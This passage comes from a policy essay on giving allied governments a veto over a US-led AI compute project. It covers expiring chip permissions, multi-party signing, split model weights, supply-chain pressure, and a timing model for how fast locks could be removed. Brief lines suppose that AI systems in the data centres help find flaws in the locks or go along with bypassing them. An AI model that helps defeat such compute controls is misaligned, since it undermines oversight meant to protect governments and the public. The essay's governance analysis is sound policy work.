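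The design requires chips to renew their permission to run because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected. Disconnecting a chip would defeat a kill switch, but here it stops the chip from receiving new permissions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that data centres kept offline for security could still take part, since an operator can carry permissions in by hand.

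A drafter then has to decide how long each permission lasts. Petrie suggests a period of days, long enough to repair a broken connection. A related design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and blocks the chip unless it receives an update roughly every three months. That is much too long for an allied veto, because a president could leave the treaty the day after a renewal and have almost three months to finish a training run. Chips should also have a limit on how much permission they can store, or a president could build up a reserve before leaving.

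Automatic signing could also weaken the veto. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, renewed twice a day. That is two billion signatures a day, too many for allied officials to consider individually, so servers would have to sign automatically. But if the servers keep signing after the US has left, the chips keep running while the allies do nothing, and the veto loses its main advantage.

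The answer is to separate the decision from the signing. *Resourced Authority* (2026) does this with a slow loop, in which people set the terms, and a fast loop, in which the chip enforces them. The servers' authority to sign could lapse every two weeks unless ministers renewed it. It could also lapse on the day a withdrawal took effect, so the allies would have to decide again what to allow.

A permission of this kind is also blunt, because it covers everything the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a veto over any use of compute as the simplest version, and a veto over particular kinds of training run as harder to build. Some uses also look identical from inside the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which is the same computation whether the person running it wants to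 repair them or exploit them.

### Signatures from several governments

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues published an early proposal for several parties to control a training run together. The parties would share a metaphorical "start switch" through digital votes and vetoes, and chips would process a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs more than one authorised person to open it. They had dangerous training runs in mind rather than a president leaving a treaty, and they called the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They also noted that veto holders would need to know enough about a run to judge it, although some details might be secret.

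Later designs usually require a set number of signatures instead of all of them. If *n* governments hold keys and a job needs *k* signatures, the number of governments that can block it is

$$n - k + 1$$

The same number of accidental failures would also stop the chips, so a stronger veto makes an outage more likely.

Suppose the eight founding allies in Forethought's plan each hold one key and the US holds none. Any one ally can block approval if all eight must sign, but it takes three to block if only six must sign. If each ally's signing service is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least one service is down for 28 days a year in total, but three or more are down together for only about 28 minutes. The failures may not be independent, since a war or a cyberattack could disable several services at once. Permissions that last for days would also keep the chips running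 through most short failures. Even so, unanimity suits an approval that governments give a few times a year much better than one that chips need every day.

The US would probably prefer the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one government is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests this as a protection against abuse, because every government on the list would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. It would protect American companies from blackmail by a single ally. But if the US is on the list, a president can sign the permission alone, which leaves the allies without a veto.

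Requiring the allies' signatures only at the start of a run is not enough either, because a run they approved before the withdrawal would continue after it. Approvals should expire partway through, so that a long run needs consent more than once.

### Splitting the model weights

A developer can encrypt a trained model's weights and divide the key among governments. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives one other point on the line. Any two governments can draw the line and read off the key. One government alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If six governments have to agree, a more complicated curve replaces the line:

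$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

Here *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random numbers. Six points determine the curve, and five leave *s* completely open.

Because the key is divided, the president could not unlock a stored model without the allies, even after a withdrawal. But a model has to be unlocked to be used, so a working data centre always has unlocked copies. If its operators can save one, dividing the key no longer protects the model. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave the device and let only approved devices decrypt them. If the approved devices also needed expiring permissions, the unlocked copies would stop running once those lapsed.

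Splitting the weights does not prevent a new training run. It protects the allies most when the existing model is far better than anything the president could train quickly, and very little when the president has enough compute to train a new one.

### Kill switches and data centres abroad

A kill switch is a poor main defence because a president can disconnect it before the allies use it, but it is useful alongside expiring permissions. If the chips have a week of permission left when the allies discover a forbidden run, a switch might stop the run the same day.

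If each founder in Forethought's plan could use the kill switches on its own, one government could shut down the whole project, although it takes four to block a major decision by voting. A hacker would also need to breach only one of the nine governments. Requiring two or three governments to act together would reduce both risks but slow the response.

If the compute is abroad, the host government can send police to the building and doesn't need to get a signal through. But the government has to notice the misuse and act. Until it does, American officials can keep using machines in Japan or the Netherlands over the network, as they did before the withdrawal.

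If an American company runs an allied data centre, a president can order the parent company to give the government access. Anthropic's same-day compliance in June 2026 suggests that the company would obey. The data centre and the servers that sign permissions therefore both need operators that the president can't command. Renting space for the servers from an American cloud provider's branch in Frankfurt would give the president a way to control them.

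### The price of stopping by default

A veto triggered by the allies' silence can also be triggered by accident. Sastry and colleagues warned that hostile actors, or AI systems with the wrong goals, might misuse a remote shutdown mechanism, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering lives. If hospitals and power companies run on the same chips as the AI project, a shutdown would stop their systems too. Someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys could disable the chips permanently, so the key holders need backups in several places.

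A group of allies large enough to block renewal could also threaten to do so unless the US gave them money or technology or changed its foreign policy. A rule that the machines keep running unless someone objects would weaken this threat, because the allies would have to shut them down openly and take the blame, so the US would have good reasons to insist on it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers ways to limit the damage when governments can't agree, such as letting a smaller number of them extend the current permission. But if one signature is enough, a government could secretly extend permission for its own data centres. Requiring a majority is safer, though a large enough group could still hold the system hostage. Under an allied veto, every extension should need signatures from several allies, not counting the American one.

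Another approach is to slow the chips instead of stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance when their permission runs out. That might keep a few vital services going. But a million chips at 1% are equivalent to 10,000 at full speed, which is about the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie sets out to prevent.

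Chips could also fall back on a short list of permitted uses, such as small clusters and models that the governments had already approved as safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* supports this solution but expects it to be very hard to build into early versions. The list also needs care, because an approved model that is harmless in a hospital may be dangerous when a million copies work for the president.

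Physically separating the machines seems the best compromise. Chips that train or run the most capable models would stop working without allied consent, and ordinary commercial chips would run unless several allies objected. A president could still try to divert the commercial chips, so drafters would want to limit how fast those chips can exchange data. But these limits may not be reliable because, as Ansari points out, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

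Even with these protections, many governments will dislike the idea. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because whoever holds the switch has power over every country that depends on the chips. An American president would have to accept the risk of a cutoff like the one Washington imposed on allied users in June 2026, but affecting far more of the economy.

### What exists in late 2026

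No allied government holds a key to American AI chips. The nearest technology in commercial use locates chips, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has moved quickly on it. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it was expanding its oversight of how customers deploy and use its technology around the world. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free monitoring software.

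The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026).

This system works in the opposite direction from an allied veto, because an American company monitors chips in other countries and the requirement does not cover data centres run by American cloud companies. Still, it shows that a chip maker can make customers accept monitoring as a condition of doing business, and allies could ask for the same terms for chips in the United States.

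Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. By mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

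This gives allies some reason to doubt industry claims that a lock is impossible, though reporting a location is much easier than enforcing a shutdown against a government. The bill and the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access are meant to keep American chips away from rivals, not to give allies any control over chips in the US.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, and the ones that an allied veto needs most were the least developed:

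| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari finds no settled answer to who should hold the keys when several parties must approve, or to what should happen when one of them does not reply. The paper cites an estimate that metering and control inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If the work began in January 2027, these controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and replace the old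 ones.

Simpler versions could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They also warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Part of the problem is how companies design the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that most high-performance chips seem to have been designed without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts attack the design.

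Chip makers are unlikely to add strong locks voluntarily. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments would probably have to require them by regulation or treaty. For an allied veto, the best time to require them is before the US joins, while companies are still designing the chips the project will use.

Until then, the allies would have to rely on people. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and leaves tamper-resistant controls for later. Inspectors can count machines and watch the doors, but can't easily tell what the machines are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where measurements can reveal how far a country has enriched its uranium. Permitted and forbidden computations leave no comparable physical evidence.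 A president can also expel inspectors on the day of withdrawal, which would clearly warn the allies but wouldn't stop anything.

### The government has the machines

The main objection to technical vetoes is that a government with the machines, the engineers and the chip designers can eventually remove or replace the locks. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars. A state that holds the chips and works on them openly is the harder case, which Petrie's paper calls its "ambitious" threat model.

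The US would be an especially difficult opponent. Nvidia is an American company, so a president might order it to help undo its own locks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the government could make Nvidia prioritise work on verification hardware by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. A president might try to use the same law to get unlocked chips. The AI systems running in the data centres could also help look for flaws in the locks.

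A president might have engineers study the locks in secret and give notice of withdrawal only once they could defeat them. If every chip had the same flaw, the allies would have few good options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that correcting flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips, and under Forethought's plan half the chips would be in American buildings.

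*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which a state finds a way around its own locks and then withholds its signature so that nobody can change the rules. A treaty should therefore let the allies issue security repairs without American consent, but require wider agreement for new restrictions. The Americans would want to inspect every repair, because a fake one could shut down their chips.

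The US could also build new chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make its own advanced chips can leave gradually this way, however well the old locks work. So a technical veto can't permanently bind a determined government, and nobody should tell the allies that it can.

### Delay, detection and parts kept abroad

The veto may need to last only long enough for allies, courts, legislators and employees to react. Whether it would depends on whether removing the locks takes longer than that reaction. Petrie tries to make removal slow by spreading the locks through each chip, so that an attacker has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the chip. Using several different lock designs would also help, because a way to defeat one would not defeat them all.

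A lock also makes it harder to get engineers to help bypass an allied veto without realizing it. An engineer might start a training run believing it was routine, but would know the purpose of removing an allied lock. Congress could strengthen this protection by making removal a crime. The protection would weaken if the president persuaded a small, loyal team to remove the lock or used AI systems that did not object.

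Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, and need not resist every attack. This is a much more realistic standard. The allies could seal the machines, compare sample chips with the approved design and require regular signals from the site. A missing signal should count as tampering, or the president could escape detection by turning off the monitors.

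Detection works best between rivals that can retaliate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement based on checking might be more stable than one with locks, because each side could respond immediately by resuming its own AI development. That reasoning applies better to the US and China than to the US and New Zealand. Most of the allies in Forethought's plan would have no comparable AI project to restart, so they need the lock to slow the president down while they decide how else to respond.

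Keeping essential parts abroad is the strongest reply, though some parts give more protection than others. The private signing keys should certainly be outside the US. In Petrie's main design, the chip stores only a public key, so taking it apart would not reveal the secret needed to sign permissions. But keeping the keys abroad gives no control over a chip once someone has removed its lock.

Model weights and machines on allied soil would remain out of reach even if every lock in the US failed. A US president would have to train a replacement model and run it on whatever compute was left in the US. The allies could make this harder by spreading chip production across countries. In 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* noted that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggested that governments might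 deliberately keep it that way.

The drafters should therefore try to put the most capable models, and the machines that run them, in allied countries under allied operators, and rely on chip locks mainly for the compute that stays in the US. The US government would resist giving up that much. Leaders of the host countries might also be tempted, since a Japanese or Dutch prime minister with the whole project on home soil would have the advantage the treaty was meant to deny an American president. Dividing the machines and weights among several hosts, so that no country could run the best model alone, would reduce that danger.

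## What the allies can do when a president leaves

Chip locks and data centres abroad slow a president down, but the allies also need a reply ready when the withdrawal notice arrives. Although they can't stop the US from leaving, they can decide in advance what consequences it will face.

Suppose a president expects to gain *V* from free use of the compute. The allies can impose a cost of *P*, and the president thinks there is a probability *q* that they will really do it. Fear of the response keeps the US in only if

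$$qP > V$$

If the president thinks a $200 billion penalty has a one-in-four chance of being imposed, it deters no more than a certain penalty of $50 billion. Making the $200 billion penalty certain would quadruple its deterrent effect without making it harsher.

A penalty probably won't deter a president who expects to rule for life. But that president will at first need help from chip companies, data centre operators and members of Congress, who have ordinary reasons to care about lost sales and supplies.

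### Binding oneself and giving hostages

A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. If the Dutch government stopped selling chipmaking machines to American factories, it would damage one of its largest companies, and a president might expect it to back down. The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that negotiators can gain strength by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. In one of his examples, a man who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

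Schelling also noted that the seller can undo the buyer's commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Bets with many people are harder to cancel, because the seller has to negotiate with all of them. An allied promise that one minister can waive resembles a bet with one person, and is much easier to bargain away than export bans that parliaments in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul would each have to repeal.

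A secret contingency plan can't deter the US from leaving, so the US has to know what the allies have committed to do. The two sides could also deadlock if they bind themselves to incompatible positions, for instance if a candidate promises voters to leave the agreement when the allies have already made their response automatic.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) examines a friendlier device, the hostage, which in business means something of value that one party places where the other can withhold it. The US would hand one over willingly when it signed, to show that it meant to stay. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, because otherwise the holder has a reason to start a quarrel as an excuse to keep the hostage.

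Forethought's plan seems to include a large hostage, since half of the project's compute is on allied soil. Its real size depends on how much of the project the US owns. If the US owns a share *s* and hosts a share *h*, and keeps only the machines at home when it leaves, it loses

$$s - h$$

On the first day, with only the founders' shares issued, the US owns about 78% of the project and hosts 50% of the compute, so leaving costs it 28% of the machines. Once investors have bought all the other shares, the US owns 52% and would lose only 2%. The hostage almost disappears as the project grows. To keep it at 28%, the US could host no more than 24% of the compute. (This assumes that ownership shares match the value of the machines.)

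### What each ally could withhold

Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the US to join. They could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking equipment, or supply China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to AI products or build a rival project. Some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Forethought concedes that many of these look unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently once they believe AGI is near and fear losing all their power.

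It also suggests that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would give up little by joining. That reasoning doesn't apply to an exit, because a president who wants to leave has already decided that the US gives up a lot by staying. The allies would therefore need to make threats that the president believes.

The timings below are rough estimates, since no ally has tried any of this against the US.

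| Lever | Who holds it | When it would bite | What blunts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany | Months for parts and servicing, years for new machines | Machines already installed; American parts in new ones |
| Chipmaking materials | Mainly Japan | Weeks to months | Stockpiles and other suppliers |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Months | An American producer; stocks of finished chips |
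| Market access | The EU, Japan, Britain and others | Months | Demand at home; fear of retaliation |
| Staff | All the allies | Days to months | People who choose to stay; AI that does their work |
| Collective shut-off rights | Whoever holds the keys | Hours to days | Removal of the locks |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. If the allies banned exports of new machines to the United States, American production would hardly change at first, because factories take years to build. Withholding spare parts and engineers would disrupt production sooner. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so a president could retaliate by blocking their export. ASML would struggle to supply anyone without them.

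Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. It usually spoils within about a year, which limits stockpiling and probably makes withholding it the fastest of the supply levers. But when Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chipmaking materials for South Korea in July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, South Korean chipmakers used their stocks, found other suppliers and kept producing. Japan had not imposed a complete ban, though, and several allies acting together would leave chipmakers with fewer alternatives.

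South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The third major producer, Micron, is American, but much of its production is in Asia, including Japan.

Taiwan perhaps has the most leverage, because TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips there. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The founders therefore couldn't count on Taiwan, which relies on American support for its defence. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which a president could try to keep running for as long as its supplies lasted.

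All of these supply measures affect future chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, against 5% for the EU. A president could carry out a forbidden training run on those machines without another delivery. A cut-off would limit how long the American lead lasted and make it more expensive to keep, but it would come too late to prevent the first run.

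Losing staff could hurt sooner. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But some of those countries would not be in the alliance, and some of the researchers have probably lived in the US for decades. The paper suggests that good salaries and important work could attract them home. That seems more promising than a ban, which governments would struggle to enforce on citizens living in California.

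Market access is an awkward tool for the founding group because Germany and the Netherlands have handed their trade policy to the EU, which is not a founder. They can restrict some exports on security grounds but can't set their own tariffs. The EU has had a law against economic coercion since 2023, but a lawful withdrawal probably wouldn't count as coercion. *Extraterritorial sanctions on trade and investments and European responses* (Stoll, Blockmans and colleagues, 2020) suggests a harsher response to US sanctions, temporarily barring American banks from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that banks use to send payment instructions. It warns that this could damage confidence in SWIFT and encourage competitors.

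The allies may also be giving away their leverage. Axios reported that in June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to the best models. If the allies wanted a veto over American compute, they could have asked for one in return for their supplies.

#### Shared shut-offs and threats of force

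Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence want several governments, as well as an international body, to be able to stop a dangerous AI project. One version would let about 30% of the members, acting together, switch off the project's compute. If that failed, individual states could escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, and then to missile strikes on remote data centres. Supporters want governments to announce well before a crisis roughly what would trigger these steps, so that voters and officials in other countries have time to see the danger and choose cooperation.

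The shared shut-off is the more useful half of this idea for an allied veto, because it is the only measure that affects machines already in the US. The 30% threshold needs care, because in a group of nine founders three governments would meet it, while six can approve a major decision. The three that lost a vote could then shut down what the other six had approved.

The military half is much less believable. Of the eight founding allies in Forethought's plan, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and its missiles come from a stock it shares with the US. The strategy is also meant for a world in which AI threatens the survival of other states, and a withdrawal notice alone would not prove such a threat.

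### Europe's attempt to save the Iran deal

After the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments tried to maintain the trade with Iran promised under the deal. Their effort tested whether allies could resist American economic pressure, though they were trying to protect their own companies rather than punish the US.

The European allies' first tool was the blocking statute, a 1996 EU law that the European Commission extended to the restored Iran sanctions in August 2018. It forbids EU companies from complying with the listed American sanctions, stops foreign court rulings based on them from taking effect in the EU, and lets companies sue for their losses. But a company that obeyed the EU risked American fines and being shut out of the American financial system. European trade with Iran was $23 billion in 2017, The National reported, while trade with the US exceeded $700 billion.

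Most large companies left Iran. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, lists Allianz, Siemens and Volkswagen among the German companies that stopped doing business there that year. Many European multinationals had American offices that the US could penalize directly, and the institute concludes that their governments could do little short of a full-scale economic war. Stoll and colleagues report that EU imports from Iran fell by 92.8% in 2019 and exports to Iran by nearly half.

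The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* counted 28 formal complaints about the Iran sanctions between August 2018 and March 2021. Many came from companies whose European banks or business partners had stopped dealing with them. So the statute often failed to protect European companies from other European companies that feared the US government more than the EU.

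The second tool was INSTEX, a company that France, Germany and Britain set up in 2019. It matched payments for imports with payments for exports, so no money had to cross a border through banks that feared American penalties. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in early 2020 worth around £500,000, according to GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction*. Its ten shareholder governments voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023.

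Iran had blocked every other deal for political reasons, according to the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023). Even if that is right, half a million pounds of trade in four years could not make up for the billions lost.

The comparison with Iran understates the allies' strength in a dispute over chips. The blocking statute tried to make companies keep trading when they wanted to stop. An export ban only has to stop companies from trading, which governments do routinely through licences and customs checks. The Iran case is a better guide to what would happen if a president threatened the foreign companies that ran allied data centres or maintained the project's chips. Those that do a lot of business in America would probably give in.

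### The sanctions clause in 2020 and 2025

The Iran deal also contained an automatic penalty, known as snapback. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could report to the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

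The US tried to use the snapback clause on 20 August 2020, more than two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Its lawyers argued that the Security Council's resolution still named the US as a participant. Britain, France and Germany immediately rejected the move, according to DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020). Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) reports that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote that the US had lost the right to invoke the clause when it withdrew. The Dominican Republic was the only other member besides the US that did not object. On 25 August Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, said it could take no further action because the members disagreed.

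By leaving, the US had therefore lost a power that it later wanted. But the text was unclear enough for the US to argue that it still had that power, and the result depended on how other governments reacted. An allied veto agreement should state that a country loses its vote on enforcement when it gives notice of withdrawal, while its duties continue until the notice period ends. A president couldn't use this rule to remove an ally's vote, because only a country's own notice would trigger it.

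Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the Iran nuclear deal, and they used the clause themselves in August 2025. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia said there were no legal grounds for using the clause, and China blamed the crisis on the American exit. A week later the Council rejected a proposal to extend the relief, again with four votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

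Russia and China could not have stopped UN sanctions on Iran from returning even with more votes, because Britain or France could have vetoed any extension of sanctions relief. The three European governments only had to start the process and keep their position for 30 days, without persuading Russia to punish Iran.

The clause applied only to Iran, however, and the deal had no automatic penalty if the US left. An allied veto needs such a penalty. Certain supplies could end a set period after the US gave notice of withdrawal, unless six of the eight allies voted to continue them. A president would then have to win over six governments to keep the supplies. If imposing the penalty required a unanimous vote instead, the president could block it by frightening a single government.

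### Writing the response in advance

Automatic responses are more believable partly because they remove the moment when each ally hopes that another will bear the cost. South Korea would lose memory sales and the Netherlands machine sales, while New Zealand would lose almost nothing. If they waited for a crisis to decide who should act, a president could offer each one a separate deal. The treaty could instead set out the steps, and each ally could put its own part into domestic law:

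1. On the day of notice, allied suppliers limit deliveries to the previous year's average, so that the US can't stockpile during the notice period.
2. When the exit takes effect, American access to allied data centres ends, along with the project's supply and maintenance contracts.
3. If the US then carries out a forbidden use, export licences for chipmaking equipment and materials lapse, and the companies responsible lose access to allied markets.

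Forethought's draft treaty has a rough version of the last step. A non-member that trains a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission can lose its "good standing" and, with it, all AI-related trade. But members have to vote on a country's standing, so the penalty isn't automatic. The draft also doesn't stop a departing country from stockpiling chips before the vote.

The allies could also reward Americans who refuse to take part. Stoll and colleagues suggest offering American companies better access to European markets if they oppose their government's sanctions at home, and working with US states that have close ties to Europe. The allies could likewise let a cloud company keep its allied customers if it refused to carry out a forbidden run. This would put pressure on the people a president needs without punishing every American business for the president's decision.

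### Escalation and lawful exits

An automatic response can make a dispute worse. In 2025 China warned that restoring sanctions on Iran might have catastrophic consequences, and Algeria said that new restrictions risked escalation. A president could answer an allied supply ban by cutting off American AI models, as Washington briefly did in June 2026, or by blocking parts that allied factories need. Governments that rely on American troops may also back down, whatever they have signed.

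The allies can reduce the danger by making each step reversible. Deliveries could resume as soon as a president cancelled the withdrawal notice and let inspectors confirm that no forbidden run had begun. If the steps were permanent, they would punish the US but give it no reason to reverse its decision. Each step also needs a clear trigger, because a false alarm about a training run could otherwise start a trade war.

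International law also limits how the allies can punish a lawful exit. Stoll and colleagues explain that countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, are allowed only in response to a breach of international law. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and cannot involve force. A country that follows the exit clause commits no breach. The allies could still take unfriendly steps that break none of their own promises, but a sudden tariff might violate World Trade Organization rules.

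The allies can avoid much of this problem if the treaty makes some benefits conditional on membership, because the US would have agreed in advance to lose them by leaving. For the heavier penalties, the allies need a duty that survives withdrawal, such as one that continues to cover the project's chips for 20 years after a member leaves. If a president broke that duty, the US would be in breach even after withdrawing, and the allies could lawfully respond with countermeasures.

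The allies should therefore penalize the forbidden use much more heavily than withdrawal itself. A government that left because the project was wasteful would lose its guaranteed supplies and its access to machines abroad, but could keep buying allied equipment for ordinary computing. A president who left to carry out a forbidden run would lose the right to buy that equipment too.

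## Calculating whether the veto outlasts the exit

Chip locks and supply bans only delay a president who withdraws from the treaty. The allied veto holds if courts, Congress, voters or allied governments reverse the withdrawal before the president finds compute that the allies can't stop. Comparing how long each would take requires only simple arithmetic, but most of the inputs are guesses because nobody has ever tried to escape an allied veto over compute.

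### The timing model

The model has five inputs, all in days. Day zero is the day the exit becomes public and the allies stop renewing permissions.

- *N* is the notice period.
- *L* is how long the permissions that the allies have already issued keep the chips running.
- *R* is how long the president needs to obtain equal compute that runs without allied consent, by removing the locks or finding other chips.
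- *P* is the secret head start, meaning the part of *R* that the president completed before day zero.
- *C* is how long courts, Congress, voters or allies need to reverse the exit.

When the last permissions expire, the locked chips stop, and the president has to wait for the replacement. That outage lasts

$$\max(0,\; R - P - L)$$

days. It measures how much the exit costs the president in lost computing time. Whether the veto works is a separate question. The president has free compute from day *R* − *P*, so the veto outlasts the exit if

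$$R - P > C$$

This test leaves out *L* on the assumption that nobody can misuse the last permissions. That assumption is generous, because if a forbidden job takes less time than *L*, the president can finish it before the chips stop, however large *R* is. A drafter should therefore make *L* shorter than the quickest job worth forbidding, which might mean a few days for a hacking campaign.

A president who obeys the notice period can't use free compute until it ends on day *N*, even if the compute is ready sooner, so the forbidden use starts on day *N* or day *R* − *P*, whichever is later. But the notice period doesn't delay a president who suspends the agreement on day zero, as the US did with the INF Treaty. It is therefore safer to calculate with *N* = 0 and treat any delay from obedience as a bonus.

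### Three designs and a year in court

The Supreme Court dismissed Goldwater v. Carter 356 days after the plaintiffs sued, which gives one real value for *C*. Because the plaintiffs lost, the case shows how long a final answer took but isn't evidence that a court would reverse an exit. The lock times in the table are illustrative.

| Design | *R* | *L* | *P* | Outage | Result when *C* = 356 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
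| Legal veto with no locks | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 356 days short |
| 180-day locks | 180 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 176 days short |
| 540-day locks | 540 | 30 | 0 | 510 | Holds by 184 days |
| 540-day locks and a 200-day head start | 540 | 30 | 200 | 310 | 16 days short |

The legal veto fails at once if the president ignores the notice period. If the president obeys it, a one-year period ends nine days after the lawsuit, while a 182-day period ends 174 days before it.

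With 180-day locks, the president loses five months of computing and then has almost six months of unrestricted use before the judges finish. The loss would probably deter a government that wants cheap computing, but a president who hopes to stay in power for good would accept it.

The 540-day locks work unless the president prepares in secret. A 200-day head start defeats them because the other side's clock doesn't start until the exit is public. The model assumes that secret work goes as fast as open work. If secrecy halves the pace, the president needs 400 days of preparation to gain 200. That much secret preparation is plausible. In 2017, the Pentagon began research on missiles banned by the INF Treaty, at least 398 days before the US suspended the treaty.

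Raines v. Byrd, which had expedited review, took only 175 days, so the 180-day locks would have outlasted it by just five days. Cutting *C* from 356 days to 175 has the same effect as making the locks last 181 days longer, and it requires a clause in a statute instead of a new generation of chips. But if the president ignores the ruling, both the exit and *C* continue.

### How quickly unlocked chips dilute the veto

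*R* is the time needed to obtain equal compute from any source, including machines already in the country. If commercial data centres without locks hold as much compute as the locked ones, and the president can seize them, *R* is little more than the time it takes to send in federal officers, and the strength of the locks hardly matters.

In the best case for the allies, every AI chip in the US has a lock on day zero and nobody can remove it. The president must then wait for new chips. World capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and raw computing capacity 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an estimate published in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. If that growth continued and all the new chips were unlocked, the chips locked on day zero would make up

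$$\frac{1}{4.6} \approx 22\%$$

of agent capacity a year later, and about 38% of raw computing capacity.

The same figures give a rough value for *R*. Let *g* be the yearly growth factor and *u* the share of new chips that have no locks. The unlocked chips match the original locked ones after

$$R = 365 \times \frac{\ln(1 + 1/u)}{\ln g}$$

days.

| Share of new chips without locks | *R* for running agents (*g* = 4.6) | *R* for raw computing (*g* = 2.6) |
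|---|---|---|
| All | 166 days | 265 days |
| Half | 263 days | 420 days |
| One in ten | 574 days | 916 days |

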